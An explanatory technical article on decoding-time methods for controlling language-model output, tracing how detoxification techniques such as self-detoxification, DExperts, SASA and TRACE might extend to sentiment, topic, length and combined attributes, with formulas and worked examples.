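# Controlling sentiment, length, topic and other attributes with decoding-time methods built for detoxification

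## Self-detoxification and the question of other attributes

Controlled text generation is the task of making a language model write text with a chosen property, called an attribute, such as a positive tone, a sports topic, a length of two sentences or an absence of insults. One way to do this is to train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. A decoding-time method leaves the weights unchanged and acts while the model generates text, most often by raising the probability of some next words and lowering that of others.

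Toxicity, roughly the rude and hateful language that models pick up from web text, was an early target of decoding-time methods, and reducing it is called detoxification. In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) described a decoding-time method that uses the model's own output as guidance. Near the end of the paper, they asked whether the idea would carry over to sentiment, length and topic. They thought it probably would, but did not test it.

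### From scores to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model might follow "So long and thanks for" with "all" at a probability of 0.44, "the" at 0.33, "your" at 0.15 and "that" at 0.08. A program draws one token at random in those proportions, so changing the probabilities can change the text. The program then adds the token to the text and runs the model again. After "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77.

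The probabilities start out as raw scores called logits. If $u_j$ is the logit of token $j$, the softmax function turns it into a probability:

$$P(j)=\frac{\exp(u_j/T)}{\sum_l \exp(u_l/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) gives a toy example of four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T=1$, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. At $T=0.5$, the top token's probability rises to 0.87. At $T=2$, it falls to 0.45, while the last token's rises to 0.08. Because a temperature of zero would require dividing by zero, software that offers the setting usually takes the top token every time. Since the weights are exponential, adding one point to a token's logit at $T=1$ multiplies its weight by about 2.7, and subtracting a point divides it by the same factor.

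Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of which would be absurd at any given point in a text. Each absurd token has a tiny probability, but there are so many that random sampling will eventually pick one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, called these tokens the unreliable tail of the distribution and argued for cutting it off. Top-k sampling, which the 2022 method uses, keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With $k=2$, the toy case leaves probabilities of 0.76 and 0.24. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total, so it keeps more tokens when the model's probabilities are spread out.

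### Scoring the text

None of the usual ways to measure the output is very good. To measure the attribute itself, researchers run a classifier over the generated texts. For sentiment or topic, they normally report control accuracy, the share of texts that the classifier puts in the requested class. This figure depends a good deal on the classifier. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, scored the output of one sentiment-control system with three classifiers and got 95%, 97.6% and 81%.

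The standard tool for measuring toxicity has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that returns a score between 0 and 1. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it. They point out that the score does not correspond to how common or how severe toxic language is, and that Jigsaw retrained the underlying model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored a large prompt set with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the last day of service is December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the 2022 toxicity measurements with Perspective API, even with a later version of the model.

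For fluency the common measure is perplexity, which captures how improbable a second language model finds the text. For a text $S$ of $|S|$ tokens to which that model gives probability $p_M(S)$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(S)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\ln p_M(S)\right)$$

If every token had probability one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality, although lower is supposed to be better, because good writing can be improbable and dull repetition is often very probable. Lorandi and Belz encountered this problem when they compared Falcon 40B, a large model they prompted in plain language, with PPLM, an older method that steers GPT-2 with a classifier. On the sentiment task, Falcon's text had a perplexity of about 1,900 without examples in the prompt, and PPLM's had about 30. Their scores were nearly equal, at 12.7 and 12.9, on SLOR, a measure that adjusts for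 how rare the individual words are. A large rise in perplexity is still a warning sign when the models are otherwise the same.

Diversity scores measure repetition. The most common one, distinct-$n$, is the number of different $n$-word sequences in a text divided by the text's length. Repetitive text scores low, but an incoherent jumble of words scores high.

### The method of 2022, step by step

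Xu and colleagues measured the toxicity of text that GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, produced under ordinary sampling. They used 5,000 story prompts from WritingPrompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and the 5,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations. On the story prompts, a larger $k$ increased toxicity, which suggested that the toxic words were in the tail of the distribution. On the toxic prompts, a larger $k$ reduced toxicity, because the toxic words were among the most probable. Cutting the tail could therefore help with the story prompts but do little for the toxic ones, and the researchers wanted a method that would work on both.

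Xu and colleagues first needed to collect toxic text. They kept all of the roughly 130,000 documents that GPT-2 Large had written in response to the toxic prompts during those sampling tests, about 26 per prompt, partly for variety and partly to save electricity.

They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on this corpus until training converged, a step they call infection. The result is an anti-expert, a language model that gives high probability to the unwanted kind of text. Its unconstrained output on the ordinary story prompts had an average toxicity of 0.592, compared with about 0.21 for GPT-2 Large under top-k sampling on the same kind of prompt.

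During generation the two models run side by side. At each position GPT-2 Large supplies its $k$ most probable tokens, the set $V^{(k)}$. The toxic copy scores the same tokens, and the program gives each candidate a new probability:

$$\bar{Q}(j)=\frac{\exp(\alpha u_j - v_j)}{\sum_{l\in V^{(k)}}\exp(\alpha u_l - v_l)}$$

In this formula, $u_j$ is the logit from GPT-2 Large and $v_j$ is the logit from the toxic copy. Subtracting $v_j$ lowers the weight of tokens that are likely under the toxic copy. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much the original model's logits still count, so a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger control. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 throughout to get the maximum control.

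With $\alpha=0$ the first term disappears, and a candidate's new probability is proportional to one divided by its probability under the toxic copy. Take three candidates to which the toxic copy gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their reciprocals are 1.43, 5 and 10, which add up to 16.43, so the program samples the candidates with probabilities of about 0.09, 0.30 and 0.61. (Xu and colleagues describe $u$ and $v$ once as logits and once as distributions. The example needs logits. With raw probabilities in the exponent, the result would be a much flatter 0.22, 0.37 and 0.41.)

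GPT-2 Large's ranking of the three candidates has no influence on this result. If it had given them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the third word would still come up six times in ten. If $\alpha$ were 1, the same probabilities would yield 0.26, 0.45 and 0.30, a compromise between the two models. So at the only setting that Xu and colleagues tested, the original model determines which words are candidates, and the inverted toxic copy determines how likely each one is to be picked.

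They argue that the shortlist protects quality because ordinary top-k sampling could also have picked any word on it. This holds for each word but less well for a whole text, since ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce a long run of ninth and tenth choices. The toxic copy is also still a general language model, so it can give a word a low probability for reasons unrelated to toxicity, such as the word being odd in that place.

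To test control in the other direction, they left out the inversion and sampled the candidates in proportion to the toxic copy's own probabilities (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in the example).

### What the experiments found

The scores below are average Perspective scores multiplied by 100. They are not percentages of toxic texts.

| Prompts | k | Original | Pushed away from toxicity | Pushed towards toxicity |
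|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story prompts | 10 | 21.56 | 13.97 (−7.59) | 23.98 (+2.42) |
| Story prompts | 20 | 20.60 | 13.35 (−7.25) | 25.72 (+5.12) |
| Story prompts | 40 | 20.89 | 14.02 (−6.87) | 27.70 (+6.81) |
| Toxic prompts | 10 | 49.17 | 26.09 (−23.08) | 57.99 (+8.82) |
| Toxic prompts | 20 | 48.03 | 23.69 (−24.34) | 58.81 (+10.78) |
| Toxic prompts | 40 | 46.98 | 24.16 (−22.82) | 59.56 (+12.58) |

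This was a strong result for its time. At $k=10$, toxicity on story prompts fell to about the level of GPT-2's training text, which averaged 13.3, and toxicity on toxic prompts fell by nearly half. PPLM, the baseline, reduced toxicity less, to 18.70 and 46.02. The method was also fast, taking 0.061 seconds per token compared with 0.043 for GPT-2 Large alone. Xu and colleagues also tested it on adversarial triggers, nonsense strings that others had designed to set off racist output. It cut the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6%, the same as PPLM.

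The large drops in the lower half of the table are weaker evidence because the toxic copy had learned from GPT-2's continuations of the same toxic prompts used in the test. The story prompts are a cleaner test, and the effect there is smaller in absolute terms, though still about a third.

The larger gap is in the evidence on fluency. Xu and colleagues report no perplexity for the steered text and no human ratings, which they left out to spare annotators from reading highly toxic passages. Their evidence of quality is diversity, the mean of distinct-1 and distinct-2, which rose from 54.05 to 82.69 on story prompts at $k=10$. But a procedure that favours improbable words will tend to raise that number whether or not the sentences are coherent. The text may well have been fine, but the published measurements are not enough to tell.

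At $k=10$, the push towards toxicity (right-hand column of the table) moved the scores by only 2.42 and 8.82 points, far less than the push away. The gap narrows as $k$ grows, and on story prompts at $k=40$ the two directions are about even. The shortlist probably explains the gap. The toxic copy scored 59.2 on story prompts when it wrote freely, but only 23.98 when it was restricted to GPT-2 Large's ten candidates. If the ten most probable next words in a story about a dog include nothing toxic, re-ordering them cannot produce a toxic word. More generally, re-ordering can add an attribute only if some candidate already has it, while removing one requires only a candidate that lacks it.

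This hardly matters for toxicity, because few people want more of it, but with most other attributes the goal is to add them. Someone who asks for a cheerful review or an article about sport wants cheerful or sporting words to appear, and those words may not be on the list when $k$ is small.

### Guidance from the model and guidance from elsewhere

Self-guided decoding-time methods steer a language model using its own outputs, prompts or internal representations. Others use a classifier, a reward model or a second language model trained separately on labelled text. The 2022 method counts as self-guided even though it runs a second model, because that model learned only from text that GPT-2 generated.

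The best-known separately trained guides come from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*. They fine-tuned an anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that human annotators had marked as toxic, and an expert on about 1.4 million that no annotator had. With $z$ for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the expert's and $z^-$ for the anti-expert's, the next-token distribution is

$$\tilde{P}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(z+\alpha\,(z^+-z^-)\right)$$

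The sum always includes the base model's logits. A larger $\alpha$ strengthens control here but weakens it in the 2022 formula.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version that used only the anti-expert, without the expert. It is the closest method to self-detoxification for which fluency figures exist. On non-toxic prompts, the chance that GPT-2 Large would produce at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 0.520 to 0.191, but perplexity doubled from about 25 to 52. With both the expert and the anti-expert, the chance fell to 0.128 and perplexity rose only to 32. The gap between the two versions was much wider for sentiment. On neutral prompts, about 50% of GPT-2's unsteered continuations were positive. Subtracting a negative anti-expert raised that to 61%, while using both raised it to 94%, so steering away from negative text seems to be a poor way of getting positive text.

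Self-guided methods still rely on human judgement. Xu and colleagues call their method unsupervised, but it depends on toxic prompts that had been identified using Perspective scores. SASA, the method Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024) present in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, needs no outside model while it runs, because it guides generation using the language model's own embeddings, the vectors that represent text. But it needs a dataset of labelled examples to find the boundary between toxic and non-toxic regions of the embedding space.

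Other methods need less. Leong, Cheng and colleagues, in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, put a negative prompt before the text to draw out the toxic tendency they want to reverse, and Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DSCD*, contrast the predictions of different layers inside one model. For each new attribute, a separately trained guide needs a new labelled corpus, while the 2022 recipe needs prompts that make the model produce the attribute, and someone has to be able to write them.

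### Detoxification at decoding time in 2026

By 2026 decoding-time detoxification was a fairly small field. According to *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), most work on harmful output has gone into alignment training, which changes the model itself. Research on decoding continues, largely on models without such training. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reran older methods on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 especially difficult prompts and a temperature of 0.1. The unsteered model gave at least one toxic completion in three for 64% of the prompts. That share fell to about 62% with SASA, 56% with DExperts, and 5% with the strongest setting of a method that uses a trained reward model. Their own method, which adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt, reduced the share to 0.3%, though it queries the toxicity scorer while it runs.

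*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that a shortage of good expert models limits methods like DExperts outside English. Subtracting one set of logits from another is now used well beyond detoxification. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classes DExperts as an early case of contrastive decoding, which now includes methods for keeping a model's answers close to a supplied document.

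### The question left open

Xu and colleagues discussed other attributes in one short paragraph. They wrote that extending the method to sentiment, length or topics was "likely feasible" but would require a new prompt dataset like the one that existed for toxicity, and they left the extension for future work. Their remark combines issues that need different evidence.

Self-detoxification may not transfer to other attributes. Toxicity suits the method because the aim is to avoid something, and a fair part of the problem lies in recognisable words. Sentiment has two poles, and the anti-expert results above suggest that moving away from one does not reliably lead to the other. Topic has many alternatives, so avoiding politics does not determine what the text will be about instead. Length fits even less well, because no ordinary word makes a text long or short in the way that a slur makes it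 toxic, and the token that ends the text occurs only once.

In 2022, self-detoxification used toxic prompts both to generate the training text for the toxic copy and as the hard half of the test. GPT-2 could only continue the text it was given, so a sentiment version would have needed a set of openings that reliably lead to gloomy or cheerful text. Later models follow instructions and can be asked for a gloomy review, so training the guide may no longer require a special dataset, although testing still does.

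Anyone who wants a short, friendly text on a given subject needs to control several attributes together, but Xu and colleagues did not discuss whether one method could do this without harm. Even when used only to reduce toxicity, their method had the unintended effect of roughly halving the already rare mentions of minority groups. Liu and colleagues noted in a footnote that their formula can include several experts and anti-experts, and Ko and colleagues thought that SASA could handle several constraints, but neither group tried this in those papers.

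## What the mathematics of decoding implies for other attributes

Most decoding-time methods built for detoxification approximate the same formula, which follows from Bayes' rule and holds for any attribute that a finished text can have or lack. One of the formula's two factors is practically impossible to compute exactly, and how well a method approximates it depends on the attribute.

### The chance that a text will end up as intended

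Write $x_{<t}$ for the text so far, $x_t$ for a candidate next token, $x_{\le t}$ for the text with that candidate added, and $a$ for the attribute. A model normally samples from $P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$. Controlled generation should sample from the probability of the token given that the finished text will have the attribute. By Bayes' rule this is

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)=P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\cdot\frac{P(a\mid x_{\le t})}{P(a\mid x_{<t})}$$

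*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) describes the fraction as a control signal that measures how much the candidate token changes the chance of success. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can ignore it and rescale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a restaurant review begins "The soup was", and the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.5, "cold" 0.3 and "superb" 0.2. Suppose also that reviews continuing with these words have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9 of being positive. Multiplying each pair gives 0.30, 0.06 and 0.18, which rescale to 0.56, 0.11 and 0.33. "Warm" is still the most likely word because the model's original probabilities are part of the calculation.

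If the probabilities were exact, this procedure would give the same results as letting the model write freely many times and keeping only the positive reviews. The steered text would be exactly as fluent as the positive reviews the model writes anyway. Yang and Klein (2021) note in *FUDGE* that filtering the model's output this way is possible but can be very wasteful. If one text in a thousand has the attribute, the program discards the other 999.

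The difficulty lies in $P(a\mid x_{\le t})$, the future factor. It is an average over everything the model might write next:

$$P(a\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_{x_{>t}}P(a\mid x_{\le t},x_{>t})\,P(x_{>t}\mid x_{\le t})$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to come, the sum has about $10^{94}$ terms.

Yang and Klein's solution is to train a small classifier to guess from an unfinished text how the complete text will turn out. They cut training texts off at every possible point and give each fragment the label of the complete text. The classifier's predictions allow some planning. In a passage steered towards space, their method produced the phrase "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". "Ship" was not on the list of space words they had supplied, but it led easily to "Earth", which was.

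Many methods also raise the future factor to a power that sets the control strength. With a power of 2, "superb" in the soup example rises from 0.33 to 0.46. This amounts to counting the same evidence twice. Yang and Klein declined to use a power because the result no longer follows from Bayes' rule, but others routinely do. Deng and colleagues use a power of 1 by default and 2 for two Qwen models, whose probabilities they found more lopsided.

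### Experts and anti-experts as a stand-in

Liu and colleagues never compute a future factor. Written with probabilities, their formula multiplies the base model's probability by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$, where $P^+$ comes from the expert and $P^-$ from the anti-expert. The connection to Bayes' rule runs through odds, the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it will not. With $\bar a$ for the absence of the attribute,

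$$\frac{P(a\mid x_{\le t})}{P(\bar a\mid x_{\le t})}=\frac{P(a\mid x_{<t})}{P(\bar a\mid x_{<t})}\cdot\frac{P^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}$$

So the ratio is the amount by which one more token multiplies the odds of the attribute. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses the same relation to calculate the attribute's probability. It multiplies the ratios for all tokens so far, converts the resulting odds into a probability and uses that as the future factor, with some adjustments for text length.

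The two approaches nearly agree when the attribute is unlikely and differ when it is likely. If a token is four times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, the plain ratio multiplies its weight by four (at $\alpha=1$), however likely the attribute already is. The future factor grows by less when the attribute is already likely. The token raises a 1% chance to 3.9%, almost fourfold, but it raises a 50% chance only to 80%, a factor of 1.6, and a 95% chance only to 98.7%. The plain ratio therefore keeps favoring the token just as strongly after the text has clearly acquired the attribute.

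For any attribute, using a ratio cancels out what the two guides have in common. A guide trained on film reviews gives words like "cinematic" a high probability everywhere. Krause and colleagues note that such words are about equally likely under the positive and the negative guide, so the ratio mostly reflects sentiment.

The formula may also explain why subtracting an anti-expert alone worked so much better for toxicity than for sentiment. Liu and colleagues used the base model in place of the expert, so the ratio becomes $P/P^-$. This is a reasonable substitute for toxicity, since most ordinary text is not toxic. It is a poorer one for sentiment, since about half of the base model's continuations of neutral prompts were already negative. Suppose one word is four times likelier in positive text than in negative text, and another is four times likelier in negative text. A proper expert and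 anti-expert separate the two words by a factor of 16. If the substitute expert is an even mixture of positive and negative text, the ratios are 2.5 and 0.625, and the factor shrinks to 4. If 95% of the mixture is of the wanted kind, as might be the case with non-toxic text, the factor is still about 13. The 2022 self-detoxification method has no numerator at the one setting tested in its paper.

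### Steering with the model's own embeddings

In *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025) find the boundary that self-disciplined autoregressive sampling (SASA) relies on. They start with about 1.4 million non-toxic and 600,000 toxic comments, run each one through the language model they want to steer, and keep the embedding of the last token.

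They then treat the two sets of vectors as two bell-shaped clouds with means $\mu_1$ (non-toxic) and $\mu_2$ (toxic) and a common covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the clouds spread. Under this assumption the best boundary between them is flat, and a formula gives it directly, without any training by trial and error:

$$w=\Sigma^{-1}\,\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2}$$

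The vector $w$ sets the direction of the boundary and $b$ is a point on it. During generation, the program adds each candidate token to the text in turn, takes the new embedding $g(x_{\le t})$ and computes its margin, the signed distance from the boundary:

$$m(x_t)=\frac{w^{\top}\left(g(x_{\le t})-b\right)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

A positive margin places the text on the non-toxic side. If the toxic and non-toxic embeddings are distributed as assumed and the two classes are equally common, the margin is proportional to the log odds that the text is non-toxic, so SASA estimates much the same quantity as the expert and anti-expert do.

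The margins still have to be combined with the model's own probabilities $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Ko and colleagues first put the margins through a softmax, which gives positive scores $\pi_m$ that add up to 1. They then look for the probabilities $p$ that maximise

$$\sum_i p_i\,\pi_m(i)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}$$

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $p$ equals the original distribution and grows as the two move apart. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one token to another must bring no gain, so $\pi_m(i)-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p_i}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(i)}$ has to be equal for all tokens. Solving for $p_i$ gives the sampling rule:

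$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\text{logit}+\beta\,\pi_m\right)$$

The program therefore adds $\beta$ times the score to each logit. The tested values of $\beta$ go up to 500, probably because most scores are tiny when they sum to 1 over a large vocabulary. The rule has the same form as the Bayes formula, with $\exp(\beta\pi_m)$ in place of the future factor. The two would be identical if the score were the logarithm of the future factor and $\beta$ were 1.

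On especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, SASA at $\beta=500$ cut the average maximum toxicity of Llama-2-7b from 0.87 to 0.426, while perplexity rose from 5.28 to 7.20. Average maximum toxicity is the highest Perspective score among 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. A competing method with a separately trained reward model reached 0.481 at a perplexity of 7.33. In one example, where the prompt was a hostile message ending in "I wish you", SASA reduced the probability of "die" from 0.03 to 0.003. These are good results for such a simple method, though Saglam and Kalogerias saw almost no effect when they reran SASA on GPT-2 Large at a low temperature.

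"Optimal" here means optimal for one token at a time. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding optimum for whole texts, which has the same form with finished texts in place of tokens. Sampling from it would again require a sum over all continuations. The paper proves that its own token-by-token rule, which has the same form as SASA's but a different scorer, does not reproduce the whole-text optimum.

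Toxicity enters SASA only through the labels on the comments. Ko and colleagues say that one can replace toxicity with another attribute, such as faithfulness, without retraining the language model, and they leave combinations of attributes to future work. The swap is mathematically valid, but whether the new boundary would steer equally well depends on three properties of the attribute.

### How early the attribute shows

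SASA learns its boundary from complete comments and then applies it to unfinished sentences. Rashid and colleagues prove that this can go wrong, because a scorer trained only to rank complete texts may assign any value to incomplete ones. In their extreme example, the scorer gives zero at every position except the last, so the program generates the whole text unsteered and detects that it is bad only at the end.

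Toxicity is fairly easy to judge from unfinished text, sentiment is harder, and irony is harder still. A slur usually makes a text toxic as soon as it appears, whatever follows, whereas sentiment can change. "I expected to hate this film" is a common way to begin a favourable review, but a boundary learned from complete reviews may well put it on the negative side.

The remedy is to train on fragments, as Yang and Klein do. Rashid and colleagues do the same with pairs of responses, assuming that if people preferred one response, its first $i$ tokens are also better than the first $i$ tokens of the other. This is false for some pairs, but they show that, with enough data, the score reflects how likely a fragment is to lead to a preferred text. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead scores a fragment by its best possible completion. An opening that leads to a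 warm review one time in ten would score 0.1 on average but close to the maximum under this rule. Averaging is right if the model will write the rest unaided, but scoring by the best completion makes more sense if the program will keep steering.

There is some evidence that a model's internal representations carry information about text it has not written yet. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the prompt representations of four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base versions. Before the model wrote any of its response, the probes could predict the response's length, which animal would feature in a story, and which option the model would choose at the end of its reasoning, all better than chance. This is encouraging for methods like SASA. But in the two tasks where the team followed the predictions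 through the response, they were best near the beginning and the end and worse in the middle, where most tokens lie. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that choosing different words will change the outcome in the direction the probe indicates.

### Two poles or many classes

An expert and an anti-expert suit attributes with two poles, but a topic such as sport has no obvious opposite. With the class-conditional guide models that Krause and colleagues use, calculating the probability of every topic at each step takes one run per topic. To avoid this, they put a topic name in front of each training text, along with "true" if the topic fits the text and "false" if it does not. During generation, the program compares the guide's predictions with "true" and with "false" for the requested topic, which takes two runs per step regardless of the number of topics.

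SASA could handle topics in a similar way, with a boundary between sport and everything else. "Everything else" would include cookery, law and small talk, which are unlikely to form a single Gaussian cluster. The formula would still produce a boundary, but not necessarily a good one.

Avoidance also works differently when an attribute has many classes. Conditioning on the absence of one class removes it and, by Bayes' rule, leaves the others in their original proportions. Suppose an uncontrolled model would write about politics 40% of the time, business 30%, sport 20% and science 10%. Conditioning on "not politics" yields 50% business, 33% sport and 17% science.

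### When the target is a number

The limits of a fixed adjustment are clearest for length. If a model has a 2% chance of producing the stop token at every position, its texts average $1/0.02=50$ tokens, counting the stop token.

Someone who wants 100 tokens might lower the logit of the stop token by 0.7. This roughly halves its odds, since $e^{-0.7}\approx 0.5$, and the chance of stopping becomes about 1%. The mean rises to almost exactly 100, as intended. The standard deviation, however, is 99. About one text in ten ends within 10 tokens and one in twenty runs past 300. The share that falls between 90 and 110 tokens is

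$$0.99^{89}-0.99^{110}\approx 0.08$$

or 8%. No other constant would do much better, because a process with a constant chance of stopping always has a spread about as large as its mean. An evaluation that reported only average length would call this method a success.

Bayes' rule itself works with a numerical target. For example, if the attribute is "between 90 and 110 tokens long" and we use the original model, the future factor of the stop token is zero up to token 89, so the text cannot end. The chance of stopping is 5.8% at token 90, 17.5% at token 105 and 100% at token 110. The right adjustment changes at every position, and computing it requires a count of the tokens so far.

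A boundary in embedding space can't specify a target length. It could separate long texts from short ones, but then a longer text would always score better. An expert model trained on 100-token texts might learn when to stop, but a request for 150 tokens would need another expert.

Language models are very unlikely to produce the stop token in the middle of a sentence and quite likely to produce it after a conclusion, so a program that merely forces an ending at token 100 will often cut the text off mid-thought. The words before the end have to lead up to it. Yang and Klein faced a small version of this problem when they had GPT-2 complete rhyming couplets with ten syllables per line. They gave their classifiers the number of syllables remaining as an extra input. One line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the method could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty clear",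 which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

The count itself may already be available inside the model. *LARFT* (2026), a study of how models follow length instructions, used probes at the first generated token to test whether the model had in effect settled on a length, and at the last token to test whether its hidden state reflected how much it had written. Information about the amount written was present from the second layer onwards. Dong and colleagues found that probes for the planned length did well on chat models and noticeably worse on base models, so a self-guided length method might have little length information to use in a base model like GPT-2.

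### Adding the adjustments for two attributes

For two attributes $a$ and $b$, the future factor becomes $P(a,b\mid x_{\le t})$, the chance that the finished text has both. Nobody wants to train a new guide for every combination, so the usual approach is to assume that the joint chance is the product of the two separate ones. In logarithms, products become sums:

$$\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a,b)=\ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\ln P(a\mid x_{\le t})+\ln P(b\mid x_{\le t})+\text{constant}$$

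To control several attributes, the program adds each one's adjustment to the logits. The version with experts adds $\alpha(z^+-z^-)$ once for each attribute. Krause and colleagues also suggested multiplying the terms from several guides to filter out several unwanted attributes at once.

This assumes that the attributes are conditionally independent given the text so far. Once you know how the text begins, learning that it will end up cheerful must not change the probability that it will be about war. Yang and Klein state this assumption and concede that it may hold only imperfectly in their own topic experiments.

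It can fail badly. Suppose someone asks for a cheerful text about war, and the model has written "She wrote to her mother about the". The table gives made-up probabilities for three possible next words.

| Next word | Model's own probability | Cheerful | About war | Both | Result of adding | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| battle | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| picnic | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
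| truce | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Asking for cheerful text subtracts 2.3 from the logit of "battle" and only 0.2 from that of "picnic", while asking for text about war subtracts 0.1 from "battle" and 2.3 from "picnic". The total penalties are nearly equal, at 2.4 and 2.5, and "truce" comes out ahead of both words with 0.54.

The additive rule correctly favors "truce", but by too small a margin. A letter that continues with "battle" has a 10% chance of being cheerful, but in this example most of those cheerful letters soon change the subject. A letter can still be cheerful or about war after "battle", but it is hardly ever both. The additive rule treats the two attributes as compatible, so nearly half the time it picks "battle", after which the request will almost certainly fail. The exact rule would choose "truce" nine times in ten.

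Attributes that overlap cause the opposite problem. If "friendly" and "polite" were practically the same attribute, adding both adjustments would double the control strength, which may make the text less fluent. Yang and Klein faced a similar problem when they represented a topic by a list of $N$ words, each with its own predictor of whether the word would appear later. Adding up all the predictors would have amounted to requiring every word on the list, so they scaled the sum by $4/N$, which is like requiring four words picked at random.

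### Better estimates of the future

Learned estimates of the future factor need a new guide for each attribute, and the additive rule ignores how attributes interact. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, has tried to calculate the factor instead. The sum over continuations is infeasible to compute for a large language model, so the group computes it exactly for a much simpler model that approximates the large one.

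*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) uses a hidden Markov model, which at every position is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, here 4,096. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the token and of the next state. Training the model on 10 million texts sampled from GPT-2 Large took about 20 hours on one graphics card and does not have to be repeated for new attributes.

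The attribute classifier also has to be simple. It gives each token in the vocabulary a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and the product of the weights is the chance that the text has the attribute. A program can then work backwards from the end of the text. Let $V_t(z)$ be the expected product of all weights still to come if the model is in state $z$ at position $t$. At the end, $V_n(z)=1$, and before that

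$$V_t(z)=\sum_{z'}P(z'\mid z)\left[\sum_{x}P(x\mid z')\,w(x)\right]V_{t+1}(z')$$

For 20 tokens, this replaces the $10^{94}$ possible continuations with a table of about 80,000 numbers, which the program calculates once for all prompts. During generation, the program only has to track how likely each state is, given the text so far.

A toy version with two states, calm and angry, shows the benefit. Suppose the remaining text will be non-toxic with a chance of 0.95 from the calm state and 0.40 from the angry one. "Shouted" and "said" are equally harmless as words. But if "shouted" makes the angry state 80% likely and "said" makes it 10% likely, their future factors are 0.51 and 0.90. The program steers away from "shouted" before any insult is in sight. (The 4,096 real states have no such convenient names.)

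With TRACE, the share of ordinary prompts for which GPT-2 Large produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 25.4% to 2.6%. Perplexity rose from 25.6 to 27.5, and generation took about 10% longer. The comparison with older methods is less reliable because Weng and colleagues took their DExperts figure from the 2021 DExperts paper, which used a version of Perspective that gave the unsteered model a share twice as high.

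A new attribute takes seconds to add, provided that word weights can capture it. Weng and colleagues compared such weights with a neural classifier, and the weights fitted the target scores clearly worse for both toxicity and political content. The weights still controlled both attributes well, which suggests that a crude classifier can be enough when combined with good predictions of the text to come. Sentiment may be harder to control because a product of weights ignores word order, so "not good, just cheap" and "not just cheap, good" get the same score.

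TRACE improves on the additive rule for combining several attributes. One can multiply the word weights of two classifiers to get a classifier for the combination, then run the backward calculation on it. This requires the attributes to be independent given the finished text, a much milder condition than the additive rule's. The two classifiers can score the same finished text separately, and the calculation then counts only the continuations that satisfy both. (Elsewhere, Weng and colleagues describe multiplying the two future factors, which would bring back the stronger assumption.) Their one test of combined attributes paired political content with non-toxicity, and the two did not conflict much in the data.

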